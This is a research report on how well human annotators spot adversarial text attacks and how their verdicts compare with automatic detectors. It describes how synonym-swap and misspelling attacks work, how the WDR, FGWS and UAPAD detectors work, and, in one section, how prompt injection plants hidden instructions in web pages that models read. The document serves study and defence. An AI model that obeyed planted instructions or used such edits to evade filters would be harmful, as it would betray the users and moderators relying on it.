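# Human detection of adversarial text attacks: accuracy, inter-rater reliability and agreement with automatic detectors

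## Text attacks, automatic detectors and the human check

An adversarial text attack is an edit, usually made by a program, that is meant to make an automatic system err without changing how people read the text. In most of the research, that system is a classifier, a program that labels texts, such as film reviews as positive or negative, or emails as spam or not spam. Because these edits often work, researchers have also built detectors, which judge whether an attack has altered a text. When a detector flags a text as attacked, the usual plan is for a person to look at it and decide.

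The human check assumes that people can recognize adversarial text. Only a few experiments have tested whether they can, how much they agree with one another and how often they agree with the detector. Those experiments take their texts from research on attacks and their baselines from research on detectors, so this section explains both first.

### Attacks on text

The idea of an adversarial attack comes from image recognition, where an attacker can change a picture so slightly that it looks identical to a person but gets a different label. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different strings of words are never indistinguishable. They therefore define a successful attack on text as an edit that turns a correct label into a wrong one while satisfying a set of linguistic constraints. These may cover meaning, grammar,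 the number of characters changed, and "non-suspicion", the requirement that the text look unmodified. Whether a text looks unmodified depends on context, since a sentence that seems normal in a small child's homework might look odd in an academic paper.

The simplest attacks change single characters, a trick spammers have long used against email filters. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) gives the example of a movie review that reads "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness". Changing "beautiful" to "beuatiful" flips the classifier's label from positive to negative. Readers have little trouble with the misspelling because the attack edits only the letters between the first and last, and people can understand jumbled words when those two letters stay in place. One well-chosen character edit per review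 cut the accuracy of a classifier built on BERT, a widely used language model, from 90.3% to 45.8%.

Word-level attacks replace words with synonyms. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a classifier labels "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" positive with 99.9% confidence. When the attack replaces "smart" with "impertinent" and "sweet" with "odoriferous", the label becomes negative, with 56.3% confidence. Most readers would notice "odoriferous", but other swaps are very hard to notice. Morris and colleagues show one in which changing "film" to "films" is enough to turn a negative label positive. A person's chance of noticing an attack therefore depends heavily on the kind of swap.

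Four kinds of attack matter for the human studies:

- Misspellings swap, drop, add or replace characters inside a word, so that the classifier fails to recognise a word that a reader restores without effort.
- PWWS, short for probability weighted word saliency, looks up synonyms in the lexical database WordNet, picks the one that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the right label, and ranks the replacements by that drop and by each word's influence.
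- TextFooler, from Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, deletes words one at a time to find those that the label depends on, then tries close synonyms of the same part of speech until the label changes.
- BAE, which Garg and Ramakrishnan introduced in *BAE* (2020), takes its replacements from BERT, which proposes words that fit the surrounding sentence.

TextFooler needs only the label and confidence score that the classifier returns for each text, with no knowledge of its inner workings. Jin and colleagues used it to reduce a BERT classifier's accuracy on IMDb film reviews from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing about 6% of the words. Other programs rewrite phrases or whole sentences, for instance by translating them into another language and back.

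### The moderation pipeline

*RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025), which also includes a small human study, describes where a detector would fit on a website that checks posts automatically. The classifier runs first and may reject a post immediately. Only posts that pass go to the detector, partly to save computation, because a detector may need to run the classifier many times to reach one verdict. If the detector flags a post, a human moderator reads it along with the classifier's label and the detector's verdict.

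Rusert explains the need for a human check with the example of a spam filter. Too many of its flags would be wrong, so automatically rejecting everything it flagged would frustrate ordinary users. A moderator can overrule a false flag but never sees an attack that gets past both the classifier and the detector.

### How three detectors decide

Rusert's experiments use three detectors (WDR, FGWS and UAPAD). Each changes the text and measures the effect on the classifier's output.

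WDR stands for word-level differential reaction, and comes from Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*. An attacker who changes as few words as possible must rely heavily on each changed word, so taking one of them away should undo the attack. WDR blanks out every word in turn, putting an "unknown word" marker in its place, and runs the classifier again each time. For word $x_i$ the measure is

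$$\mathrm{WDR}(x_i) = s_{y^*} - \max_{y \neq y^*} s_y$$

where $y^*$ is the label that the classifier gave to the full text and $s_y$ is its raw score for label $y$ once $x_i$ is gone. A positive number means that the label survives the loss of the word. A negative number means that it flips.

Mosca and colleagues examine a film review that calls the film "the worst trash" and "a sick joke". On the original review, the classifier's score for "negative" is 6.89 higher than its score for "positive". Blanking out "worst", the most important word, cuts that lead to 3.43 but doesn't change the label. The attack changes "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly", after which the classifier labels the review positive with a lead of 4.02. Blanking out "tough" returns the label to negative with a lead of 3.64, and blanking out "silly" instead does the same with a lead of 2.75. Blanking out a word the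 attack didn't change, such as "absolutely", leaves the label positive with a lead of 0.79.

WDR then sorts these numbers and feeds the list to a second model, which is trained to classify the text as attacked or not. This model receives none of the text itself. After training on PWWS attacks against IMDb reviews, it caught 94.2% of new ones. Without retraining, it caught 97.3% of TextFooler attacks and 96.3% of BAE attacks on IMDb reviews.

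Frequency-guided word substitution (FGWS) detects attacks by using the fact that they tend to replace common words with rarer ones, a pattern Mozes and colleagues found for every attack and dataset they examined. FGWS replaces each word that was rare in the classifier's training texts with its most frequent near-synonym, if that is more frequent than the word itself, and runs the classifier on both versions of the text. If confidence in the original label drops by more than a set threshold, FGWS flags the text. In the romantic comedy example, it changes "impertinent" back to "smart" and "odoriferous" back to "sweet", and the classifier returns to "positive" with 99.9% confidence. FGWS flags the text because confidence in "negative" has fallen from 56.3% to almost zero.

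Mozes and colleagues set the threshold so that FGWS would flag no more than 10% of the unaltered texts in a tuning set. FGWS is weak against attacks whose replacement words are not especially rare. BAE is plausibly one of these, because it looks for words that suit the sentence. When Mosca and colleagues ran FGWS on BAE attacks, it detected 50.2% of them in IMDb reviews but only 18.5% in the much shorter reviews from Rotten Tomatoes.

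Gao, Dou and colleagues (2023) describe UAPAD in *On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection*. It leaves the words of a text unchanged and adds a fixed shift to the list of numbers that represents the text inside a classifier. They compute the shift in advance, using unrelated texts, by searching for a single small one that changes the classifier's label on most inputs. The detector runs the classifier once without the shift and once with it at a chosen strength, and flags the text if the two labels differ. This works because an attacker who wants to stay close to the original text moves it only just across the boundary between two labels, so a small shift moves it back. An ordinary text usually sits further from the boundary and keeps its label.

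Gao and colleagues report an accuracy on successful PWWS attacks of 82.5% for short film reviews, 81.2% for IMDb and 94.4% for news items. When failed attacks, in which a program altered the text without changing the label, are included, accuracy falls to 78.8%, 77.5% and 86.3%. The drop makes sense for a detector of this type, but it also shows that the question is ambiguous, because someone asked whether a program altered a text should say yes to a failed attack as well.

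Rusert tested all three detectors under the same conditions, using PWWS attacks on four text datasets with three or four classifiers for each. Half of the texts were attacked, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Texts | WDR | FGWS | UAPAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news items) | 92.3–94.0% | 88.7–91.5% | 90.8–94.1% |
| IMDb (long film reviews) | 80.3–88.2% | 82.2–90.5% | 70.0–77.0% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (short film reviews) | 55.5–77.1% | 81.8–83.7% | 78.8–81.1% |
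| SST-2 (short film reviews) | 64.0–80.8% | 63.0–82.3% | 69.4–83.1% |

*Accuracy on ordinary PWWS attacks, lowest to highest across classifiers, from Rusert.*

A detector's accuracy can vary widely even when the source of the text and the attacking program stay the same. On Rotten Tomatoes reviews, WDR scores 77.1% when it guards one classifier and 55.5%, barely better than chance, when it guards another. Accuracy depends on the classifier and the kind of text as well as the detector, so a single figure for a detector can be badly misleading.

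WDR, FGWS and UAPAD all rely on the classifier's reaction, which a human reader cannot see. A reader may find "tough trash" clumsy but cannot tell from the text that blanking out "tough" would change the classifier's label. UAPAD's shift does not correspond to any wording. FGWS comes closest to using evidence that a person shares, because a rare word like "odoriferous" tends to look rare to people too, but its result still depends on a change in the classifier's confidence. Rusert's moderator sees the two programs' labels but not the measurements behind them.

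### Hits, false alarms and prevalence

A person or an automatic detector can correctly flag an attacked text, miss it, correctly pass an unaltered text, or wrongly flag it. A two-by-two table of verdict against truth separates these four outcomes. The figures below are calculated for 1,000 attacked and 1,000 unaltered texts, using the rates that Mozes and colleagues measured for FGWS on successful PWWS attacks against IMDb reviews.

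| | Text was attacked | Text was unaltered |
|---|---|---|
| Judge says "attacked" | 764 (hits) | 93 (false alarms) |
| Judge says "not attacked" | 236 (misses) | 907 (correct passes) |

The hit rate is the share of attacked texts that the judge calls attacked, here 76.4%. The false-alarm rate is the share of unaltered texts that the judge calls attacked, here 9.3%. Neither rate means much alone, since a judge who calls every text attacked has a perfect hit rate. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 83.6% in this table, but it combines the two kinds of error and changes with the mix of attacked and unaltered texts.

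That mix is the prevalence: the share of attacked texts among all those being judged. Experimenters like to set it at a half. On a real website it is presumably far lower, and this changes what a flag is worth. With prevalence $p$, hit rate $H$ and false-alarm rate $F$, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{pH}{pH + (1-p)F}$$

At the published FGWS detection and false-alarm rates, 89% of flags are correct when half of the texts carry an attack. If we assume, for illustration, that only one post in a hundred carries an attack, the same rates imply that among 10,000 posts the detector would catch about 76 of the 100 attacks and raise about 921 false alarms. Fewer than 8% of its flags would then be correct. A moderator checking them would find nothing wrong with most of the flagged posts, which is unlikely to build trust in the detector.

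### Detectors in 2026

The newest detectors target a different kind of attack, called prompt injection. Language models now read web pages, emails and documents on people's behalf, and an attacker can plant an instruction in that material in the hope that the model follows it. Unlike the attacks above, a planted instruction is often a plain sentence that any reader would understand, although some attackers hide it in parts of a page that do not show on screen. Findings about how well people spot swapped synonyms may therefore not apply to prompt injection.

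Even the strongest models still trade missed attacks against false alarms. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested detection on 9,175 pairs of web pages. The pages in each pair differ only in whether they contain an attack instruction, and most pairs were built around instructions found on live websites. Reading the pages' HTML code, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra falsely flagged 14.3% of the clean pages, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 falsely flagged 4.0%. Since half of the pages carry an attack, the published accuracy figures imply that GPT-6 Astra missed about 3.5% of the attacks and Claude Opus 5.5 about 20%. A far smaller model that the team trained for this task did better on both counts, falsely flagging 1.4% of the clean pages and missing about 2% of the attacks.

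It did so on pages much like those it had trained on, which matters because a detector's accuracy can vary widely between test sets. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen small detectors, each with its threshold set to allow 1% false alarms. One of them, PIGuard, caught 95.1% of the planted instructions in one benchmark but only 2.1% in another. At its default setting, it also flagged the message "Password updated." as an attack. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, found a similar problem with false alarms. A detector with a nearly perfect score on its standard test blocked about a third of a set of harmless prompts that touched on security.

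Some of the new detectors examine the internals of the language model they protect, much as WDR examines the classifier's scores. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared five such methods and separated attacks that the model obeyed from attacks that it ignored. For these detectors too, detecting an attack turned out to be a different task from detecting whether it worked. The method that tracks the model's attention was better at detecting attacks that worked, while another, trained to recognise that an injection is present, was better at detecting those that failed.

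## What annotators are asked to judge

The question "has this text been attacked?" is as ambiguous for a person as it is for a detector. Researchers have put at least five different questions to annotators, the people they recruit to judge texts:

- Did a program or a person alter this text? The experimenter knows the answer, and the annotator has to guess it.
- Does the text look altered? Its suspiciousness is the degree to which a reader believes that a computer has altered it.
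- Which words changed? Detectability is the share of the altered words that annotators pick out.
- Does the text still deserve its original label? An attacked text is valid if people would still give it that label, so that a positive review still reads as positive.
- Did someone alter the text in order to fool a classifier? This asks about a purpose as well as an edit.

Surveys often use one answer to measure both whether a text is altered and whether it looks altered. An annotator who calls an unaltered review "computer-altered" is wrong, but the answer is still good evidence that the review looks suspicious.

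*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) measured suspiciousness, detectability and validity separately in a survey of 378 people. The researchers also use a broader term, naturalness, for the impression that a person produced the text, and include suspiciousness, detectability, grammar and clarity of meaning in it. Other researchers simply ask people to rate how natural a text reads, so two papers that report "naturalness" may have measured different things.

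### When a text counts as suspicious

Morris and colleagues, who listed non-suspicion among the constraints on a successful attack, also proposed a test for it. Judges read a shuffled mix of original and attacked texts and answer the question "Is this text real or computer-altered?" If $a$ of the $n$ judges who read an attacked text call it computer-altered, the text passes as non-suspicious when

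$$\frac{a}{n} \leq \varepsilon_{\mathrm{ns}}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{ns}}$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. They don't recommend a value, and the right one presumably depends on the attacker. Someone who has to get a single message past an alert reader needs a threshold near 0, while someone who posts hundreds of fake reviews can afford to lose some.

Morris and colleagues collected ten verdicts on each text. *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) lists the votes for a few of these texts. In one review, TextFooler had changed "paper thin supporting characters" to "paper lean favours qualities", among other changes, and seven of the ten judges called the result computer-altered. In another, the only change was from "special" to "singular", and one of the ten judges called it computer-altered.

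The definition does not account for how suspicious a text looked before the attack. Five of the ten judges called a review of "a formula family tearjerker told with a heavy irish brogue" computer-altered before any program had changed it, and five said the same of the attacked version. With a threshold of 0.4, the attacked version fails the test, but so would the original. Dyrmishi and colleagues handle this better, because they treat the rate at which people suspect unaltered texts as the level an attack should aim for.

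### Whether an attack has to look natural

An attacker can change a pixel by too little for the eye to notice, but can't change text that gradually, since there is nothing between "film" and "films". A few attacks come close by substituting characters that look alike, but a swapped word is always visible. Researchers therefore adopted a weaker requirement, that a reader who sees only the attacked version should not suspect anything.

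Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that many real attackers don't need to hide their changes. Someone who posts abuse wants it to get past a filter and still be understood, even if it looks mangled. The paper compares two ways of disguising a crude sentence about a toaster. PWWS replaces "toaster" with "wassailer" and makes nonsense of the rest. A real-world attacker puts a space in the middle of the swear word and adds "peace peace peace" at the end, which is obvious tampering but preserves the meaning.

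Chen and colleagues built an attack called ROCKET from tricks such as extra spaces, stray characters, dropped or swapped letters, and distracting words. Annotators rated how well attacked texts kept their harmful meaning, with 2 as the highest score. For toxic posts, ROCKET scored 1.98, PWWS 0.94 and TextFooler 0.87. BERT-Attack, which like BAE takes its replacement words from BERT, scored 0.35. The three word-swapping attacks are supposed to read naturally, but they lost much of the message. Morris and colleagues also accept that some attacks don't need to avoid suspicion. For example, people who download an illegally shared PDF may know that the uploader has altered it and not care.

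The reply is that some attacks have to get past the filter and then deceive a person. Tonni and colleagues cite phishing emails, whose recipients have often learned to look for errors, and fake reviews, which are useless if readers dismiss them as computer-made. *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks*, a blog post by Dyrmishi, describes a lottery scam that begins "You have win the lottery." Many filters might miss it, but most people would hesitate to trust it. A fluent version could get past both. Chen and colleagues concede that spam and fake news work better when they look natural. They claim only that a natural look should come second when it conflicts with getting through the filter and keeping the message.

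Both sides seem right about their own examples, which differ in whether the attacker needs to deceive the reader. But visible tampering is useful to a moderator whoever the post was meant for, so suspiciousness is worth measuring even when the attacker doesn't care about it. The surveys, however, mostly cover attacks meant to go unnoticed. Dyrmishi and colleagues left out character-level edits because people spot them easily, but Chen and colleagues think real attackers use these edits most. Almost all of the texts in the surveys are also film or business reviews, which Chen and colleagues criticise as a poor stand-in for spam, abuse or misinformation.

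### Hard cases

The questions come apart on texts like these:

| Text | Altered? | Looks altered? | Original label still right? | Meant to fool a classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unaltered review with a typo | No | Perhaps | Yes | No |
| A synonym swap that fails to change the classifier's label | Yes | Perhaps | Usually | Yes |
| "hardly memorable" changed to "just memorable" | Yes | Perhaps not | Doubtful | Yes |
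| A swear word that its author splits with a space | Yes, by a person | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Ordinary writing contains many errors. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), a grammar checker reported an average of 10.8 errors per review in unaltered IMDb reviews and 11.7 in the same reviews after TextFooler had attacked them. An annotator who treats every error as a sign of an attack will therefore raise many false alarms. Some annotators may do this, since 186 of 1,000 verdicts on original reviews in the survey by Morris and colleagues were "computer-altered".

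Readers can just as easily make the opposite mistake and take an attack for an ordinary typo. In an example from Tonni and colleagues, a misspelling attack removes one letter from "graced", so the review begins "gaced with the kind of social texture and realism". Most readers would probably assume the writer mistyped, and they couldn't tell otherwise from the sentence alone, because a person and a program can produce the same typo.

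People also alter words on purpose. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues extracted more than 600,000 altered spellings that people had written themselves. An annotator asked "Is this computer-altered?" should, strictly speaking, answer no for every one of them, but a moderator would still want to catch those meant to evade a filter.

A failed attack leaves a moderator with no label to correct. Rusert's RedHerring attack deliberately keeps the classifier's label correct while adding words that make the detector flag the text, for example by changing "without stickiness" to "without any stickiness". Someone has altered that review, but not to fool the classifier, so an annotator who takes the question about purpose literally should answer no.

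Edits that change what the text means are the most awkward case. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey of the field, points out that an adversarial example no longer serves its purpose if the correct answer changes along with the classifier's answer. Morris and colleagues print a review that calls a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable". TextFooler changed "hardly" to "just", and the classifier's label went from negative to positive with 99.8% confidence, but many readers would also call the edited review positive.

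Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues measured how often this happens when people write the attacks. They asked 43 crowd workers to change film reviews one word at a time. After each attempt, a web page showed the classifier's prediction and coloured the words that mattered most to it. The researchers told the workers to preserve meaning and grammar and required them to try at least 15 rounds of changes on each review. The workers flipped the classifier's label on 48.8% of 170 reviews. A separate group then rated the sentiment of each result from 1 to 5, with an average of three or four people per text. The researchers counted a mean above 3 as positive and below 3 as negative.

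Only 58% of the successful human-written attacks kept their original sentiment. In the other 42%, the classifier's new label was correct as far as the raters could tell. TextFooler kept the sentiment in 93% of cases, and three other programs did so in 82% to 86%. People preserved meaning less often than the programs because the live feedback strongly tempted them to change what the review said, which is the easiest way to change a good classifier's label.

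Successful attacks are more likely than failed ones to change a text's meaning. When the workers failed to flip the label, 90% of their altered reviews kept the original sentiment. For BAE, the figure was 97% after failed attacks and 82% after successful ones. Morris et al. and Dyrmishi et al. showed their annotators only successful attacks, so their samples probably contain more changes of meaning than samples that included failed attacks would.

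Dyrmishi and colleagues checked validity against a baseline. Their participants gave 71.9% of the attacked texts the original label and 88.8% of the unaltered texts the label in the dataset. Because participants disagreed with some labels even without an attack, the 17-point difference between these rates is a fairer estimate of the attacks' effect than the full 28-point shortfall. Their figure for BAE, 55.4%, is far below the 82% that Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues found. One likely reason is that Dyrmishi and colleagues used texts of at most 50 words, in which one or two word swaps can remove most of the evidence of what the reviewer thought.

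A valid text doesn't need to mean the same as the original. TextFooler changed a description of a film from "surprisingly romantic ride" to "surprisingly sappy motorbike", which changes the meaning whether or not it changes the correct label. Morris and colleagues note that an edit can also preserve the meaning but change the correct label. For example, replacing "why" with "wherefore" does this if the classifier's job is to separate modern English from early modern English.

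### How the set-up shapes the answers

The three largest sources of human verdicts on suspiciousness differ in several ways that could affect their results.

| | Morris and colleagues | Dyrmishi and colleagues | Tonni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | Film reviews, about 20 words | Film and business reviews, up to 50 words | Film reviews, about 21 words |
| Attacks | TextFooler and a stricter version of it | Nine word-level attacks | Three word-level attacks and one misspelling attack |
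| Answers | Real or computer-altered | Written by a human or computer-altered | Five-point scale |
| Share of texts attacked | Half | Half | Four in five |
| Annotators | Crowd workers | Crowd workers and people recruited through LinkedIn, universities and similar channels | Crowd workers, with a check by three colleagues |

In all three surveys, annotators saw each text alone when asked about suspicion, like a moderator who has no original to compare. If they had the original, they could tell whether the text was altered by comparing the two. Researchers instead use pairs to ask how much the edit matters. Morris and colleagues warn that people shown pairs tend to call two sentences "similar" when they share most of their words, even if they mean different things, so they asked whether the changes preserved the meaning.

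Annotators who can see the original text do not necessarily agree more. In *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025), annotators saw both versions, with the changed words in colour, and rated how close they were on a five-point scale. On film reviews, the ratings of each text differed from their median by 0.61 points on average, the same as in the earlier study, in which people rated suspiciousness without seeing the original.

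In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, when participants saw only the attacked texts, the reported rate of grammar errors was highest for CLARE, another word-level attack, and lowest for BERT-Attack. When they also saw the originals, the order reversed. The researchers conclude that grammar is a poor guide to naturalness, but the wording of the questionnaire suggests a simpler explanation. Participants were asked whether the text respects grammar rules when they saw it alone, but whether the attack introduces errors when they also saw the original, so "yes" had opposite meanings. If "yes" answers to the first question were counted as errors, the reversal is only a coding mistake. The published numbers fit this explanation well but can't prove it.

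How well annotators detect an attack depends on what they already know. Dyrmishi and colleagues first asked people to mark the altered words in a text only if they had judged it to be computer-altered. Later they showed other attacked texts and said how many words had changed. Giving that number reveals the attack and makes annotators more likely to find altered words by chance. For example, someone who picks four words at random from a 20-word sentence with four altered words will find 20% of the altered words on average.

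A yes/no question makes annotators pick an answer even when they aren't sure. The wording can also mislead them, since an attacked review is both "written by a human" and "computer-altered". Tonni and colleagues tried to avoid both problems with a scale from 1, very confident that a person wrote the text with no computer alteration, to 5, very confident that a computer altered it. But calculating a hit rate from the scale requires a cutoff. If only 4 and 5 count as suspicion, annotators suspected 27% of the attacked texts. If everything above 1 counts, they suspected 71% of the attacked texts, but also 61% of the unaltered ones.

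Annotators' judgments also depend on how common they expect attacks to be. Tonni and colleagues didn't tell annotators in the main survey that four in five sentences were attacked, and people may have assumed an even split. In a smaller survey with 750 ratings, they told annotators that attacked sentences outnumbered unaltered ones. The mean score rose from 2.42 to 2.64 for attacked sentences and from 2.05 to 2.42 for unaltered ones. The hint made people more suspicious of both kinds of sentence and, if anything, worse at telling them apart. However, the smaller survey had only 151 ratings of unaltered sentences, so the narrower gap could be chance.

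Practice can help annotators understand an unfamiliar task, but it also teaches them to look for whatever was in the examples. Rusert gave people five practice texts and explained any wrong answers. Dyrmishi and colleagues told annotators only that a program had replaced some words with others, without mentioning synonyms. Trained annotators better represent moderators, while untrained ones better represent people reading reviews or opening a phishing email.

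It is harder to judge who the annotators are and how carefully they work. Morris and colleagues paid five cents per verdict, which rewards quick guesses, and later recommended adding a qualifying task and some easy items with known answers. Tonni and colleagues paid 13 cents and included attention checks. They also had 75 sentences rated by three native English-speaking colleagues who did not know the study's purpose. These three disagreed with one another about as much as the crowd workers did, which suggests that careless work was not the main source of disagreement. Fluency may not explain it either, since in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, people with professional proficiency in English spotted attacks more accurately than native speakers. None of the three teams selected annotators for experience in moderation.

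Annotators in those surveys also never saw the classifier's label or the detector's result. Rusert's annotators saw both, which is closer to a moderator's job but makes their answers harder to interpret. The detector's result may sway annotators, so their agreement with it may partly measure its influence. The classifier's label is also a clue, since an obviously wrong label suggests tampering and a correct one suggests that the text is unchanged, even if a program has rewritten half the sentence.

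## How accurately people spot attacked texts

Most of the early evidence came from the people who built the attacks. Dyrmishi and colleagues list 15 papers that introduced an attack. Only three of the teams behind them checked whether readers suspected anything, and none of the three used more than six judges. In two later, larger surveys, people gave yes-or-no verdicts and were right about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a third, which used a five-point scale, people could barely tell attacked reviews from ordinary ones.

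### Yes-or-no verdicts

Morris and colleagues mixed 100 short film reviews that TextFooler had successfully attacked with the 100 originals, and collected ten verdicts on each text from crowd workers. Each worker had completed more than 5,000 earlier tasks, with an approval rate above 99%. The workers answered "computer-altered" in 570 of the 1,000 verdicts on attacked texts and 186 of the 1,000 on originals, so they were right 69.2% of the time. Most of their mistakes were judging attacked texts to be real. Their "computer-altered" verdicts were right 75.4% of the time, and their "real" verdicts 65.4%.

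The team then built a stricter version of TextFooler, which accepts only very close synonyms and runs its output through a grammar checker. Readers' accuracy on these texts fell to 58.8%. With the same rules but a different method of searching for word swaps, it was 56.9%. An attacker can therefore bring readers close to guessing, but far fewer attacks succeed. The original TextFooler fooled the classifier on 86.6% of the reviews it tried, and the stricter version on 10.6%.

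Dyrmishi and colleagues tested nine attacks with 378 participants. Each participant read five attacked and five unaltered texts, one at a time, and never saw two versions of the same text. Participants judged 60.33% of the attacked texts and 21.43% of the unaltered ones to be computer-altered. This equals 69.5% accuracy on an even mix of the two, almost exactly what Morris and colleagues found for TextFooler alone.

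The agreement is reassuring, but both figures depend on how heavily the programs edited the texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately chose texts across the whole range of editing, with up to 40% of the words changed. According to their appendix, more than a quarter of the judgments on attacked texts involved texts with over 35% of the words changed. TextFooler normally changes about 19% of the words in a short film review, and far fewer in a long one. Since suspicion rose with the number of changed words, 60% is probably too high for typical attacks.

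### Separating skill from suspicion

A reader's hit rate depends both on how well they can tell attacked texts from ordinary ones and on how readily they call a text altered. Signal detection theory separates these two factors. It assumes that each text gives the reader some impression of strangeness, which can be placed on a line from normal to odd. Unaltered texts vary along this line because some people write oddly. Attacked texts seem odder on average, but the two groups overlap. The reader picks a threshold and calls every text beyond it altered. A more suspicious reader has a lower threshold, and so gets more hits and more false alarms.

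If both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, the distance between their centres, measured in units of that spread, is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the hit rate, $F$ is the false-alarm rate, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$, $z(0.84) \approx 1$ and $z(0.16) \approx -1$. This distance is called sensitivity. At $d' = 0$ the reader can't tell the two kinds of text apart at all. The threshold has its own measure:

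$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

A positive $c$ means that the reader is reluctant to say "altered", and a negative one means that the reader says it freely.

None of the three surveys reports $d'$ or $c$, so their values here were calculated for this report from the published results. For Dyrmishi and colleagues, $z(0.6033)$ is 0.26 and $z(0.2143)$ is −0.79, which gives a $d'$ of about 1.05. For Morris and colleagues, $d'$ is 0.18 plus 0.89, or 1.07. Both groups of readers were somewhat reluctant to say "altered", with $c$ at 0.26 and 0.36. At a $d'$ of 1.05, a reader will find a random attacked text stranger than a random unaltered one about 77% of the time.

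Morris and colleagues report only accuracy for the stricter version of TextFooler. That accuracy implies a $d'$ of 0.44 if the workers had no bias toward either answer, or 0.54 if they mistook originals for attacked texts as often as before, so sensitivity roughly halves in both cases.

Applying the same false-alarm rate to each of the nine attacks gives this ranking:

| Attack | Called computer-altered | d′ |
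|---|---|---|
| PSO | 68.5% | 1.27 |
| PWWS | 65.5% | 1.19 |
| BERT-Attack | 63.9% | 1.15 |
| Kuleshov | 63.9% | 1.15 |
| TextFooler | 61.5% | 1.08 |
| IGA | 59.1% | 1.02 |
| CLARE | 55.9% | 0.94 |
| BAE | 50.6% | 0.81 |
| FGA | 46.5% | 0.70 |

*Share of attacked texts that participants suspected, from Dyrmishi and colleagues, with d′ calculated from a false-alarm rate of 21.43%.*

FGA, which repeatedly refines word swaps from a pool of candidates, was the hardest attack to spot. It had an advantage, because FGA and IGA could change at most 20% of the words, while the other attacks could change up to 40%. This limit can't fully explain the result, since people suspected IGA's texts more often than those of CLARE or BAE.

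Participants with professional proficiency in English suspected 64.6% of the attacked texts, compared with 57.0% for native speakers and 54.8% for people with limited proficiency. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe this as higher accuracy, but they give no false-alarm rates for the three groups, so the professional group may only have been more suspicious. If native speakers suspected 21% of the unaltered texts and the professional group suspected 28%, for example, the two groups would be equally sensitive. One hint of this is that, among texts they had already called altered, native speakers picked out 48.4% of the changed words and the professional group 43.9%.

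### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes the two bell curves are equally wide. They may not be, because some attacked texts contain a single harmless swap and others are close to gibberish. If attacked texts vary more than originals do, $d'$ will depend somewhat on where readers put the threshold.

Pooling everyone's verdicts is a bigger problem, because it can make the group look less skilled than its members when some readers are more suspicious than others. For example, two readers could both have a $d'$ of 1.5 even if one is cautious and suspects 50% of attacked texts and 7% of unaltered ones, while the other suspects 93% and 50%. Averaging their rates gives 72% and 28%, and a $d'$ of only 1.15. Differences between texts cause a similar problem.

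*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), in which people guessed whether their online teammates were human or AI, checks for this by calculating $d'$ for each participant as well as for the whole sample. It adds half a hit, half a false alarm and one extra trial of each kind to avoid infinite values for people with perfect scores. Individual $d'$ values would tell us little about the participants in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, because each saw only five texts of each kind. With the same correction, someone who got all ten right would score 2.77, and a single false alarm would lower that to 2.06.

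### Ratings on a scale

Tonni and colleagues asked workers to rate reviews on a five-point scale from 1 (surely human) to 5 (surely altered). Workers saw a mix of originals and reviews altered by four attacks, but no worker saw two versions of the same review. The published counts cover 603 ratings of originals and 2,412 of attacked reviews. The mean rating was 2.05 for originals and 2.42 for attacked reviews, both on the human side of "uncertain".

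To compare this with a yes-or-no survey, someone has to decide which ratings count as "altered". There are four possible cutoffs:

| Ratings counted as "altered" | Attacked reviews | Original reviews | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | 70.6% | 61.2% | 0.26 |
| 3 to 5 | 35.9% | 23.5% | 0.36 |
| 4 and 5 | 27.0% | 17.1% | 0.34 |
| 5 only | 8.9% | 3.3% | 0.49 |

*Calculated from the counts of each rating in Tonni and colleagues.*

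Tonni and colleagues report the first and third of these. Moving from the stricter cutoff (only 4 and 5) to the looser one (everything above 1) raises the detection rate from 27% to 71%, but sensitivity barely changes. Calculated from rounded percentages, $d'$ goes from 0.34 to 0.27, while the threshold $c$ falls from 0.78 to −0.42.

Tonni and colleagues call the 27% "ridiculously low" and point out that the looser cutoff brings their hit rate closer to the 60.3% that Dyrmishi and colleagues found. But with that cutoff, their readers also suspected 61% of unaltered texts, compared with 21% in Dyrmishi and colleagues' earlier survey. On the measure that takes both rates into account, the two surveys differ widely with either cutoff.

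The 0.49 in the bottom row might mean that attacked reviews vary more than originals, or it might be noise, since only 20 originals were rated 5. Sensitivity is low even without assuming normal distributions. If you pick one attacked review and one original at random from these ratings, and count ties as half, the attacked one has the higher rating 57.8% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

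### Telling readers how common attacks are

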